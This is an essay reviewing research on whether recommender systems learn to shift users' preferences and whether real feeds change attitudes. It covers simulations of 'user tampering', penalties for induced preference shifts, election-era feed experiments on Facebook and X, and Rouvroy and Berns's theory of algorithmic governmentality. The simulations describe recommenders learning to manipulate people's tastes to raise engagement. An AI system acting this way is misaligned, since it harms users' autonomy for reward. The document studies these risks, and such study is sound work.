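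To test this, the researchers built a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a whole point at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should therefore always defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still trained only on immediate reward. The copying favoured cooperators because constant cooperation averages 0 points per step, while constant defection averages −0.5.

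They found the same pattern in a simulated news service where showing people an article always increases their interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Moving learners between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, largely fixed the problem in the simple game but did not work well for the news service.

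Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a ranking system for weeks and keep the one with the best retention. Even if each version predicts only immediate reactions, choosing between them this way would reward lasting effects on users. This selection is much weaker than in the news simulation, which copied the winners every ten steps, so it might reveal much less.

### User tampering

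Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating people's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can influence people's preferences and doing so would increase its reward. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended if trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The long-horizon recommender that shows Lena poker exploits user tampering in this sense.

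Such a system doesn't need an explicit model of anyone's opinions. If people who see certain articles early on click more often later, training can reinforce showing those articles early, even if the system has no representation of why this leads to more clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with simulated users who each received 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

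Showing this user only left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average. Suppose that ten right-wing articles were enough to reach the maximum. They would produce about 1 click, and the next 20 left-wing articles would produce 15, for a total of 16.

The researchers trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and it settled on a strategy like this. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the same for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist user, whom its recommendations could not polarise, articles that user already liked.

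The strategy gained surprisingly little over a simple rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced tampering when a safer policy did about as well. But the simple rule also polarises people a little by accident, because it shows a partisan about three opposing articles during its random phase. A learner might also struggle to discover tampering in noisy data from real users if it adds so little reward in a clean simulation.

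### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposes checking for such effects before a recommender goes live. The method uses records of what past recommenders offered and what people picked.

Those records don't contain preferences, so the method has to infer them. It assumes a rule linking preferences to choices, under which people are more likely to pick items that suit them. A neural network estimates someone's preferences from their history. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the rule, predict people's next choices well. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulate a person's choice from a list of items it offers. They then add the list and the choice to the history, estimate the person's preferences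 again and repeat.

The forecast alone doesn't show whether a shift is a problem. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare it with two baselines that they consider relatively safe. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is how those preferences would have developed if the person had seen random items. They call this "natural" change and use it as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. For each baseline they calculate:

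distance = value of the chosen items under the new preferences − value of the same items under the baseline preferences

If a feed turns Lena into a poker fan, she may highly value an evening of poker videos that she would once have thought a waste of time, and the distance is then large. To discourage such shifts, the researchers make the recommender maximise the value of items under a person's initial, current and "natural" preferences, weighted equally, instead of under current preferences alone. The recommender then scores best with items that all three versions of the person would like.

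They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. At each step, users moved towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to their existing preferences. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The table shows the average total for each recommender when it was trained and evaluated with the simulation's true rules.

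| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving users' preferences into one region of the circle, and its recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic system shifted preferences the same way, but less strongly. Adding the penalty kept preferences much closer to both baselines. The researchers describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but the long-horizon system lost about 30%, a drop few companies would accept voluntarily, and ended up below even the myopic system without the penalty.

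A real company can't observe preferences, so it would also have to rely on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues used that model to evaluate the unpenalised long-horizon system, it estimated the system's value under "natural" preferences at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised system higher. An audit of this kind might therefore identify the safer of two recommenders but greatly understate how far the other one shifts users' preferences.

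Calling the random baseline "natural" makes it sound more neutral than it is. In the simulation, people's preferences also drifted when they saw random items, but towards the opposite side from where the myopic and long-horizon systems pushed them. Whether that drift deserves protection is both an ethical and a technical question.

### Tastes that help to set the score

Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the objective. Reinforcement-learning recommenders usually count each reaction when it occurs, so the score depends on the user's tastes at that moment, which the system can influence.

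In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. But it also makes him a believer, and each one he sees after that scores +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 over two steps and 100 over three, so converting him earns more reward than doing nothing over any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of tastes and an irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, causing the change always earns more over a long enough horizon.

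Using Bob's initial tastes as the standard would protect him in this example. But if he had started out believing conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him even after he changed his mind. Using his final tastes would give the system an incentive to convert him immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of them requires that a policy be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every set of tastes Bob might have, and in his case only doing nothing meets that requirement.

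### People who resist

So far the simulated users have simply let their tastes change. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who notice their opinions moving and click less. Leaving out the influence of friends, a click changes an opinion as follows:

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × previous opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

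Opinions run from −1 to 1. Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, someone starts at 0, and the feed always recommends content at 1. One click moves their opinion to 0.3, and clicking every time eventually moves it to about 0.43. If they then skip a recommendation, it has no direct effect, and their opinion falls back towards 0, from 0.43 to 0.18 in one step.

A reactive user becomes less likely to click whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it began. In this example, with a tolerance of 0.25 and a rule that halves the chance of clicking, every click halves the chance of another, so the probability of clicking tends towards zero. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this happens when the recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from the user's starting opinion. Friends who keep clicking can still pass on the feed's influence, so ignoring the feed does not fully protect a user.

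Resistance of this kind could weaken the incentive to change people. A long-horizon system that lost clicks whenever it pushed too hard might learn to stay within people's tolerance, although the platforms in this model follow fixed or periodically exploring policies and do not learn this. The model also assumes that people can tell how far their opinions have moved, which is hard when the change is slow. It always pulls opinions back towards their starting point, so it rules out the lasting change that critics of feeds fear most.

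### Simulated users and real ones

In all these simulations, the researchers designed the users' tastes to be changeable, so the results cannot show that real feeds change anyone. Krueger and colleagues say that the shifts in their news service occur "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, but they wrote the rule that makes polarisation benefit the recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that they used a setting in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ.

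The simulations support the claim that if a system can change people's tastes and gains by doing so, ordinary training methods can teach it how, without anyone asking for it. Real recommenders face a harder learning problem, with millions of items instead of three news sources, and any one video probably has a tiny effect on someone's tastes. But they also learn from far more people, so even a small average effect might be enough to influence training. Experiments on people are needed to find out how easily tastes can be changed.

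### Long horizons in deployed recommenders

The other half of the condition concerns the systems that companies run, many of which still look only one step ahead. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice of predicting the chance that someone will briefly engage with each item, then showing the item with the highest chance. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) say that reinforcement learning remains scarce in very large recommenders because there are so many items to explore and rebuilding existing systems is costly and risky.

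YouTube's recommender, described in a 2019 paper, is the best-known exception. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the cleanest public case of a formal reinforcement-learning result in an already sophisticated production system. The recommender credits each recommendation with the viewing that followed. But it learns from past sessions run by an older system, and it does not correct for what that system recommended next. If the older system always followed Lena's first poker video with gardening, the poker video would get credit for 5 minutes, less than the 6 from two gardening videos. The new system would initially miss the sequence that produces more viewing, though it might find it after retraining on newer sessions.

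A system that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily have a long horizon. Kuaishou's OneRec handled about a quarter of requests after its initial tests, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that OneRec learns to agree with a separate scoring model instead of optimising long-term reward. Its successor, OneRec-V2, has a playing-time reward that also has a short horizon, because it scores one video at a time.

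Other systems do optimise over longer periods. Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest trained a recommender to maximise predicted reactions over a whole session and tested it on a video streaming platform. It raised the number of videos people watched for more than 10 seconds by 15.81% compared with a one-step system. Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of the relationship between viewers and creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this raised average watch time in its short-video feed by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, and describes the gain as highly significant for a service of that size.

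Companies can also reward recommendations for the behaviour that follows them without using reinforcement learning, by training an ordinary model to predict that behaviour. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the shopping app Taobao does this for its videos. Taobao's model predicts how much related viewing will follow a video in the same session, and how much the person will watch the same creator over seven days. A system like this would credit Lena's first poker video with the time she spent on the second, which creates much the same incentive as in the two-step example.

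Pinterest has gone further and made new interests an explicit goal. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe rewards for later saves, downloads and screenshots, which the company now uses in its home feed, search, related posts and notifications. In the home feed, they also doubled the training weight of posts that people engaged with even though the posts were unlike any of their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content rose by 0.18%. Outside the ranking model, the engineers choose how much weight to give each prediction, aiming to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. This resembles the outer layer of selection that Krueger and colleagues warned about, except that here the long-term goal is deliberate.

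Such systems have an incentive to change users, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, if changing users' tastes would increase the behaviour the systems are rewarded for. The gains these companies report do not show whether the systems respond to this incentive, because viewing and return visits would rise if a feed changed people's tastes or if it got better at finding what they already liked. A company could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning groups of users to myopic or long-horizon feeds for several months, then offering everyone the same varied menu. If the groups still chose differently, the feeds would have affected the people themselves as well as what they were shown.

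## Whether feeds change attitudes and tastes

Researchers have tested whether feeds change real people by randomly assigning users to different feeds and then asking about their views. Most of the large experiments concern American politics. Many measure affective polarisation, or hostility towards the opposing party, often by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards that party from 0 to 100. Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. If views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

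### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In one of several experiments Meta ran with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that, on Facebook, 48.1% of what these users saw came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% for users who kept the algorithm. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. They used the two platforms less and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Yet the researchers detected no significant change in affective polarisation, opinions on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard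 deviations.

In a second experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December 2020, and reported the results in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For a random half of the users, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. The like-minded share of their feeds fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, and the share from sources with opposing politics rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

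The researchers measured eight political attitudes after the election, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and none changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans or people with poor digital skills, and found none.

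These estimates are precise, but the change in political content was modest. People in the control group saw an average of 143 like-minded posts a day, and those in the treated group saw 92. For the median American user, only about 7% of posts were explicitly political. At that rate, the treatment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day, during an election that people were also hearing about on television and from their families.

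Both experiments also left the feeds of participants' friends unchanged. Someone with a chronological feed still saw posts from people whose own feeds came from the algorithm, so it could influence them indirectly. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

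Other experiments in the project had similar results. Taking reshared posts out of Facebook feeds had no significant effect on polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effects on attitudes or turnout, in a study of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

All these experiments took something away from existing users of the platforms. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and they warn that increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

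### A copy of YouTube with adjustable recommendations

Researchers who build their own platform can make its recommendations more slanted as well as less. Liu, Hu and colleagues recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a site that looked like YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025).

In the first three experiments, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations drawn from YouTube's own. In the "balanced" version, two agreed with the video the person had just watched and two disagreed. In the "slanted" version, three agreed and one disagreed. Sessions lasted about 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and immediately after it, and the researchers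 combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

Slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but rarely changed their attitudes. In one experiment on the minimum wage, conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 points, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became more conservative by 0.05 points. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, although each experiment could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 points.

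The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their attitudes, though almost 90% said they had learned something new.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that 23 minutes is too short. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found that the median exposure lasted 101 seconds. Many of those experiments found strong effects.

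A bigger limitation is that people watched nearly the same things on both versions of the site. Across the first three experiments, slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives. Such a small difference in viewing would be unlikely to change anyone's mind about gun control.

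Giving people a different first video had a clearer effect. When recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, but there was no discernible difference when recommendations were balanced. So these videos could persuade people a little, and a recommender that follows one video with similar ones may preserve that effect. The experiments offer little evidence that one slanted session radicalises ordinary viewers, but they can't rule out effects on a small susceptible group or from months of viewing.

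### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Most like-minded posts are not hostile, so a feed might affect people more through its tone than through its political balance. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X in summer 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a language model, which scored political posts for eight traits. These included hostility towards the other party, opposition to cooperating with it and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these traits, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

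After three days without changes, the extension reranked the feeds for a week. One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
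| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X.

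The estimates are less precise than that comparison suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Removing 91% of hostile posts and adding 23% also had effects of about the same size, which is odd. The added posts may have been more noticeable, or chance may have inflated one estimate or reduced the other.

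Still, the experiment is direct evidence for premise 4, because reranking real feeds was enough to change how people felt about their opponents. The intervention was much better targeted than Meta's, which may explain why one week on X changed these feelings when three months on Facebook did not. But the researchers designed the rankings, so the results show what a feed could do, not what X's own algorithm does.

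### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's algorithm without modifying it. In 2023, users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and recorded which feed each person already used. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

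The 4,965 people who finished the study fall into two experiments. 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, and assigning some of them to "For You" tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithm, which is X's default, and assigning some of them to the chronological feed tested the effect of switching it off. Meta's experiments had no group like the first.

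| Average at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
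| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on the algorithm moved people in a conservative direction on every measure in the table, and every shift was statistically significant. An index combining all the questions about policies and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in attitudes, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

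Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on attitudes. The combined index moved an estimated 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Because this group was three times as large, the estimate is precise enough to make a reversal of 0.12 very unlikely. The asymmetry is therefore more than one result narrowly reaching significance and the other narrowly missing it.

Neither change detectably affected party identification or affective polarisation, although people did change their views on particular questions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change in a few weeks. Their result for affective polarisation doesn't contradict the reranking experiment, which changed the number of hostile posts much more selectively.

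### How an effect can outlast the algorithm

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 3 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 1 point more common. The share of posts from political activists was 6 points higher, while the share from news organisations was 15.5 points lower. The change in views could therefore have come partly from seeing less conventional news, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of seeing more conservative posts.

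People whom the researchers switched to the algorithm also followed more conservative activists. Chronological feeds show posts from every account a person follows, so if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

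Suppose Omar follows 40 accounts that post equally often, and four of them are conservative. His chronological feed is then 10% conservative. He switches to the algorithm, which shows him posts from unfamiliar activists, and he follows five conservative ones who post as often as the others. Nine of the 45 accounts he follows are now conservative, so his chronological feed would be 20% conservative. If an experiment then moves him back to the chronological feed, he still sees posts from the activists he followed. A researcher who compares him with someone still using the algorithm may find little difference in what they see or think, even though the algorithm has doubled the conservative share of his chronological feed.

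An effect could also last without any change in whom people follow, since someone convinced by an argument doesn't forget it when the feed changes. Researchers would therefore expect a null result from switching an algorithm off if it had never influenced anyone, or if it had influenced people long ago and the effect had lasted. The Meta experiments show that three months without the algorithm did not noticeably change people who had already used it, but they don't show how it affected those people when they first encountered it.

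The X experiment also does not show that Facebook's algorithm changed people's politics in the past. Facebook carries less political content than X, and nobody in these studies switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had not been using it.

New follows like Omar's are the proposed explanation for the asymmetry on X, but the researchers did not test this by randomly changing whom people follow. The increase in follows also looks small beside the change in attitudes. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, while unfavourable views of Zelensky rose by 7.4. New follows may help preserve an effect that came mostly from reading the algorithmic feed. A more direct test would switch the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, and measure how much of the change remained.

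The two groups also differed before the experiment. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups comparable and found the same asymmetry. However, they acknowledge that people who seek out a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control, and that these differences may affect how they respond to an algorithm.

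Experiments in which people leave a platform roughly test the explanation, because leaving removes both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. Before the 2020 election, researchers paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. This reduced self-reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so the result fits the explanation but adds little support for it.

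### What outside experts made of the X experiment

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), four outside experts all considered the study rigorous but disagreed somewhat about how to interpret it.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the effects seem to come from engagement and amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. On this view, X's algorithm promoted whatever drew reactions, and in the United States in 2023 that content happened to be conservative. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, put more weight on ownership, noting that platforms may influence users differently depending on their owners' preferences. The dispute matters for predicting the effects in other countries, where the most engaging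 posts may lean another way. It matters less for premise 4, which is only that exposure changes people. That premise holds if an algorithm changes people's opinions, even if nobody designed it to be political.

Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, emphasised that the change was limited. She described it as a shift in specific attitudes within existing political identities, not proof of mass manipulation. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid pointed out that all the participants already used X regularly, so the results don't show how the algorithm would affect a new user. She added that X changes its algorithm constantly, so the results might be different today.

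### Ratings, prices and the next choice

Premise 4 also covers tastes, such as a liking for crime series or cooking videos. The best-known experiments on tastes concern anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a recommender's supposed prediction of how much they would like a television programme. The researchers had manipulated the predictions, and participants' ratings, given immediately after watching, moved towards them. Another experiment showed the same effect with jokes.

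A recommender that learns from such ratings will underestimate its errors. Suppose someone would have given a programme three stars but, after seeing a prediction of 4.5, gives it 3.5. The system records an error of one star when the true error was 1.5.

It is less clear that anyone's taste has changed. A person who is unsure whether a programme deserves three stars or four may copy the system's rating without enjoying the programme any more. In two later experiments, published in 2018, the same team found that manipulated recommendations also changed how much people would pay for songs. That result is harder to attribute to uncertainty about a rating scale, although people may be just as unsure what a song is worth. The ratings experiments didn't test what people chose to watch afterwards, and short-video feeds don't normally show viewers a predicted rating.

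One result from the YouTube-like site comes closer to testing taste, because it compares people's choices from similar sets of recommendations. Liu and colleagues randomly gave moderates a liberal or a conservative first video. When the recommendations were balanced, both groups went on to choose liberal videos at about the same rate. When the recommendations were slanted, people who had started with a conservative video chose far fewer liberal ones. The first video therefore seems to have influenced later choices by changing what the site offered rather than what people preferred.

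That is only one video, and a month of such videos might have a different effect. News viewing stayed higher after the hidden-video experiment on YouTube, but YouTube was still recommending more news, so the rise isn't clear evidence of a new taste either.

### Change over years

The longest of these experiments lasted about three months, whereas many people have used feeds for more than a decade. How much a short-term effect matters depends on how much of it survives. Suppose a feed has the same effect every week, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect carries over from one week to the next. The total then approaches:

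long-run effect = weekly effect / (1 − r)

A week with fewer hostile posts raised warmth by 2.1 degrees. If a fifth of the effect carried over each week, the long-run effect would be about 2.6 degrees. If nine-tenths carried over, it would be 21 degrees, a very large change on a 100-point scale. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended and not again, so their data can't distinguish between these cases.

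The X experiment offers weak evidence that effects level off. After seven weeks on the algorithm, people who had switched to it gave much the same answers as long-term users. If the effect had kept growing for years, the long-term users should have been considerably more conservative. However, the two groups were different kinds of people to begin with, and the algorithm may have changed since the long-term users joined. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of reducing like-minded content depended on how long someone had been a member, but that doesn't show how years of membership had already affected users.

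All the feed experiments described here studied adults, most of whom already used the platform, so they provide no evidence about someone who gets a first feed at 13 and forms many of their tastes while using it. Experiments on newcomers would be more informative, because it is too late to measure the attitudes and tastes that long-time users had before they started.

Even a ten-year experiment of this kind would miss some effects if it assigned feeds to individuals. A feed that rewards angry posts may lead politicians and video makers to produce more of them, and people in both the treated and control groups would then see them. To measure this effect, researchers would have to change the feed for whole communities and compare them with communities whose feed stayed the same.

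## Rouvroy and Berns on acting before a desire is formed

Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns argue that automated systems increasingly act on what people are likely to do before those people have worked out what they want. The experiments on attitudes and tastes would miss this effect because they compare what people want after using different feeds, and there may be no earlier preference to measure.

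Rouvroy and Berns call this algorithmic governmentality. They adapted "governmentality" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it in a 1978 lecture for "the conduct of conducts", or shaping how other people are likely to act. Foucault thought that law prohibits, discipline prescribes, and a third kind of power, which he called "security", regulates the conditions in which people act. To reduce traffic in its centre, a town could ban cars, train people to travel differently, or narrow the roads until drivers prefer another route, and algorithmic governmentality most resembles the last of these.

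### From traces to surroundings

In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) divide the process into three stages, which in practice merge and reinforce one another.

In the first stage, organisations collect and store data automatically, often before they know what they will use it for. People leave most of this data behind without deciding to give it to anyone, but nobody steals it either, so they have no theft to resist. A record of one purchase or one journey seems harmless because it means almost nothing until someone combines it with other records. It also seems objective, since a person who wasn't trying to communicate anything can't have been lying.

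In the second stage, software searches the data for correlations and generates hypotheses from them, whereas a traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis and tests it. The resulting rules so seem to come from reality itself rather than from anyone's judgement. Rouvroy and Berns accept that correlations are useful but warn against treating them as sufficient. A correlation isn't a cause, and acting on a prediction based on one can help make the prediction come true.

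In the third stage, organisations use the correlations to anticipate what individuals will do. They match each person to a profile, usually one the person can't see, and adjust the person's surroundings to fit it. This makes disobedience or unusual behaviour less likely without forbidding either. Rouvroy and Berns expect this stage to rely increasingly on surroundings that gather data and adapt in real time, as online ones already do.

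Rouvroy and Berns's examples include credit, insurance and online shopping, but a short-video feed fits their description better than most of these. Skips and pauses are the traces, a model relates them to the behaviour of millions of other viewers, and the next video changes the person's surroundings. Unlike a loan decision, which usually begins with an application, a feed can start playing before anyone asks for anything.

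### Bypassing the person who reflects

Rouvroy and Berns's central claim is that none of these stages needs a person who thinks about what they are doing. The data are "infra-individual" fragments, too small to reveal much about anyone, and the profiles are "supra-individual" patterns found across many people. Suppose Nadia pauses for two seconds on a wedding video. If other people who pause on such videos often watch advertisements for rings, the system can show her a ring advertisement. Nobody asks whether she is thinking of getting married, and if she paused only to look at the cake, she has no chance to say so.

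Older ways of governing people gave them more to respond to. A state publishes a law before enforcing it, and people can break it and defend themselves in court. Confession requires people to examine their motives. Even the "average man" of nineteenth-century statistics was a standard that people could reject as unlike them. But people have no relationship with what Rouvroy and Berns call their "statistical double", the set of correlations that stands in for them, even though it affects how organisations treat them.

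This matters to Rouvroy and Berns because they don't think anyone becomes a reflective subject once and for all. Rouvroy (2016), in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l’art de ne pas changer le monde*, argues that people keep becoming subjects, partly by stating their motives and intentions to themselves and others. People also need to be able to hold back from things they could do. When a system responds to Nadia's pause, she doesn't need to state her intentions or hold back.

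### Pre-emption

According to Rouvroy, algorithmic governmentality operates by pre-emption, which ensures that something merely possible either definitely happens or can't happen at all. Pre-emption removes the alternative in advance, so no one has occasion to disobey, judge or punish. By contrast, a law against theft leaves theft possible, and a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), the record of a 2014 seminar, Rouvroy mentions an Amazon patent for shipping orders before customers have finalised them. Another example, an imaginary one, is a life insurer that scans online forums for victims of domestic violence and refuses to cover them, as if they were almost already dead.

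Feeds only partly meet this definition. If a system correctly gives someone a 70% chance of finishing a video, there is still a 30% chance that they won't. Feeds come closer to making something impossible when they never show a video, because nobody can watch it there. In tests, for example, Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 sharply reduced views of videos with little or no viewing history. But people can still search for such videos or follow a link from a friend. The term fits feeds better in a weaker sense, as acting on predicted behaviour, usually through a person's surroundings, before the person has formed or stated a choice.

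Rouvroy and Berns also argue that errors can't throw such a system into crisis. If Nadia skips the advertisement, the system records the skip and refines her profile. When a system is meant to catch every terrorist or fraudster, the people running it may not even regard false alarms as failures.

This worries them because they think failure helps people and societies to change. A law that works badly can provoke protests, court cases and repeal, while a bad recommendation is simply replaced at the next update. They draw on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, for whom individuals develop by resolving tensions between things that don't fit together. On this view, a system that tries to remove every mismatch between people and their surroundings also removes something people need in order to change.

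However, recommenders don't learn from all their errors. They get little feedback on videos that they wrongly expect someone to dislike, as the celebrity reminders on the Chinese video platform suggested. Lenders face the same problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Such systems therefore correct themselves less well than Rouvroy and Berns suggest. But Rouvroy and Berns's political worry still stands, because people have even less to argue about in public when errors are hidden.

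### The fare to Pisa

The article illustrates this kind of power with a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa, leaving in three days, and finds a fare of €180. The traveller checks other sites for about half an hour, finds nothing cheaper, and returns to the first site, where the fare is now €230. Rouvroy and Berns explain that the airline has assigned the customer a "captive traveller" profile and expects the rise to alarm them into buying. On a different computer with a different IP address, the fare is still €180. They conclude that the aim is to produce action without the "formation" or the "formulation" of a desire.

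They don't name the airline or report any data. A student thesis from about the same time, *Price discrimination in online airline tickets based on customer profiling?* (Schrader, 2013), followed four European airlines on four routes for a month and found no evidence that profiling affected fares.

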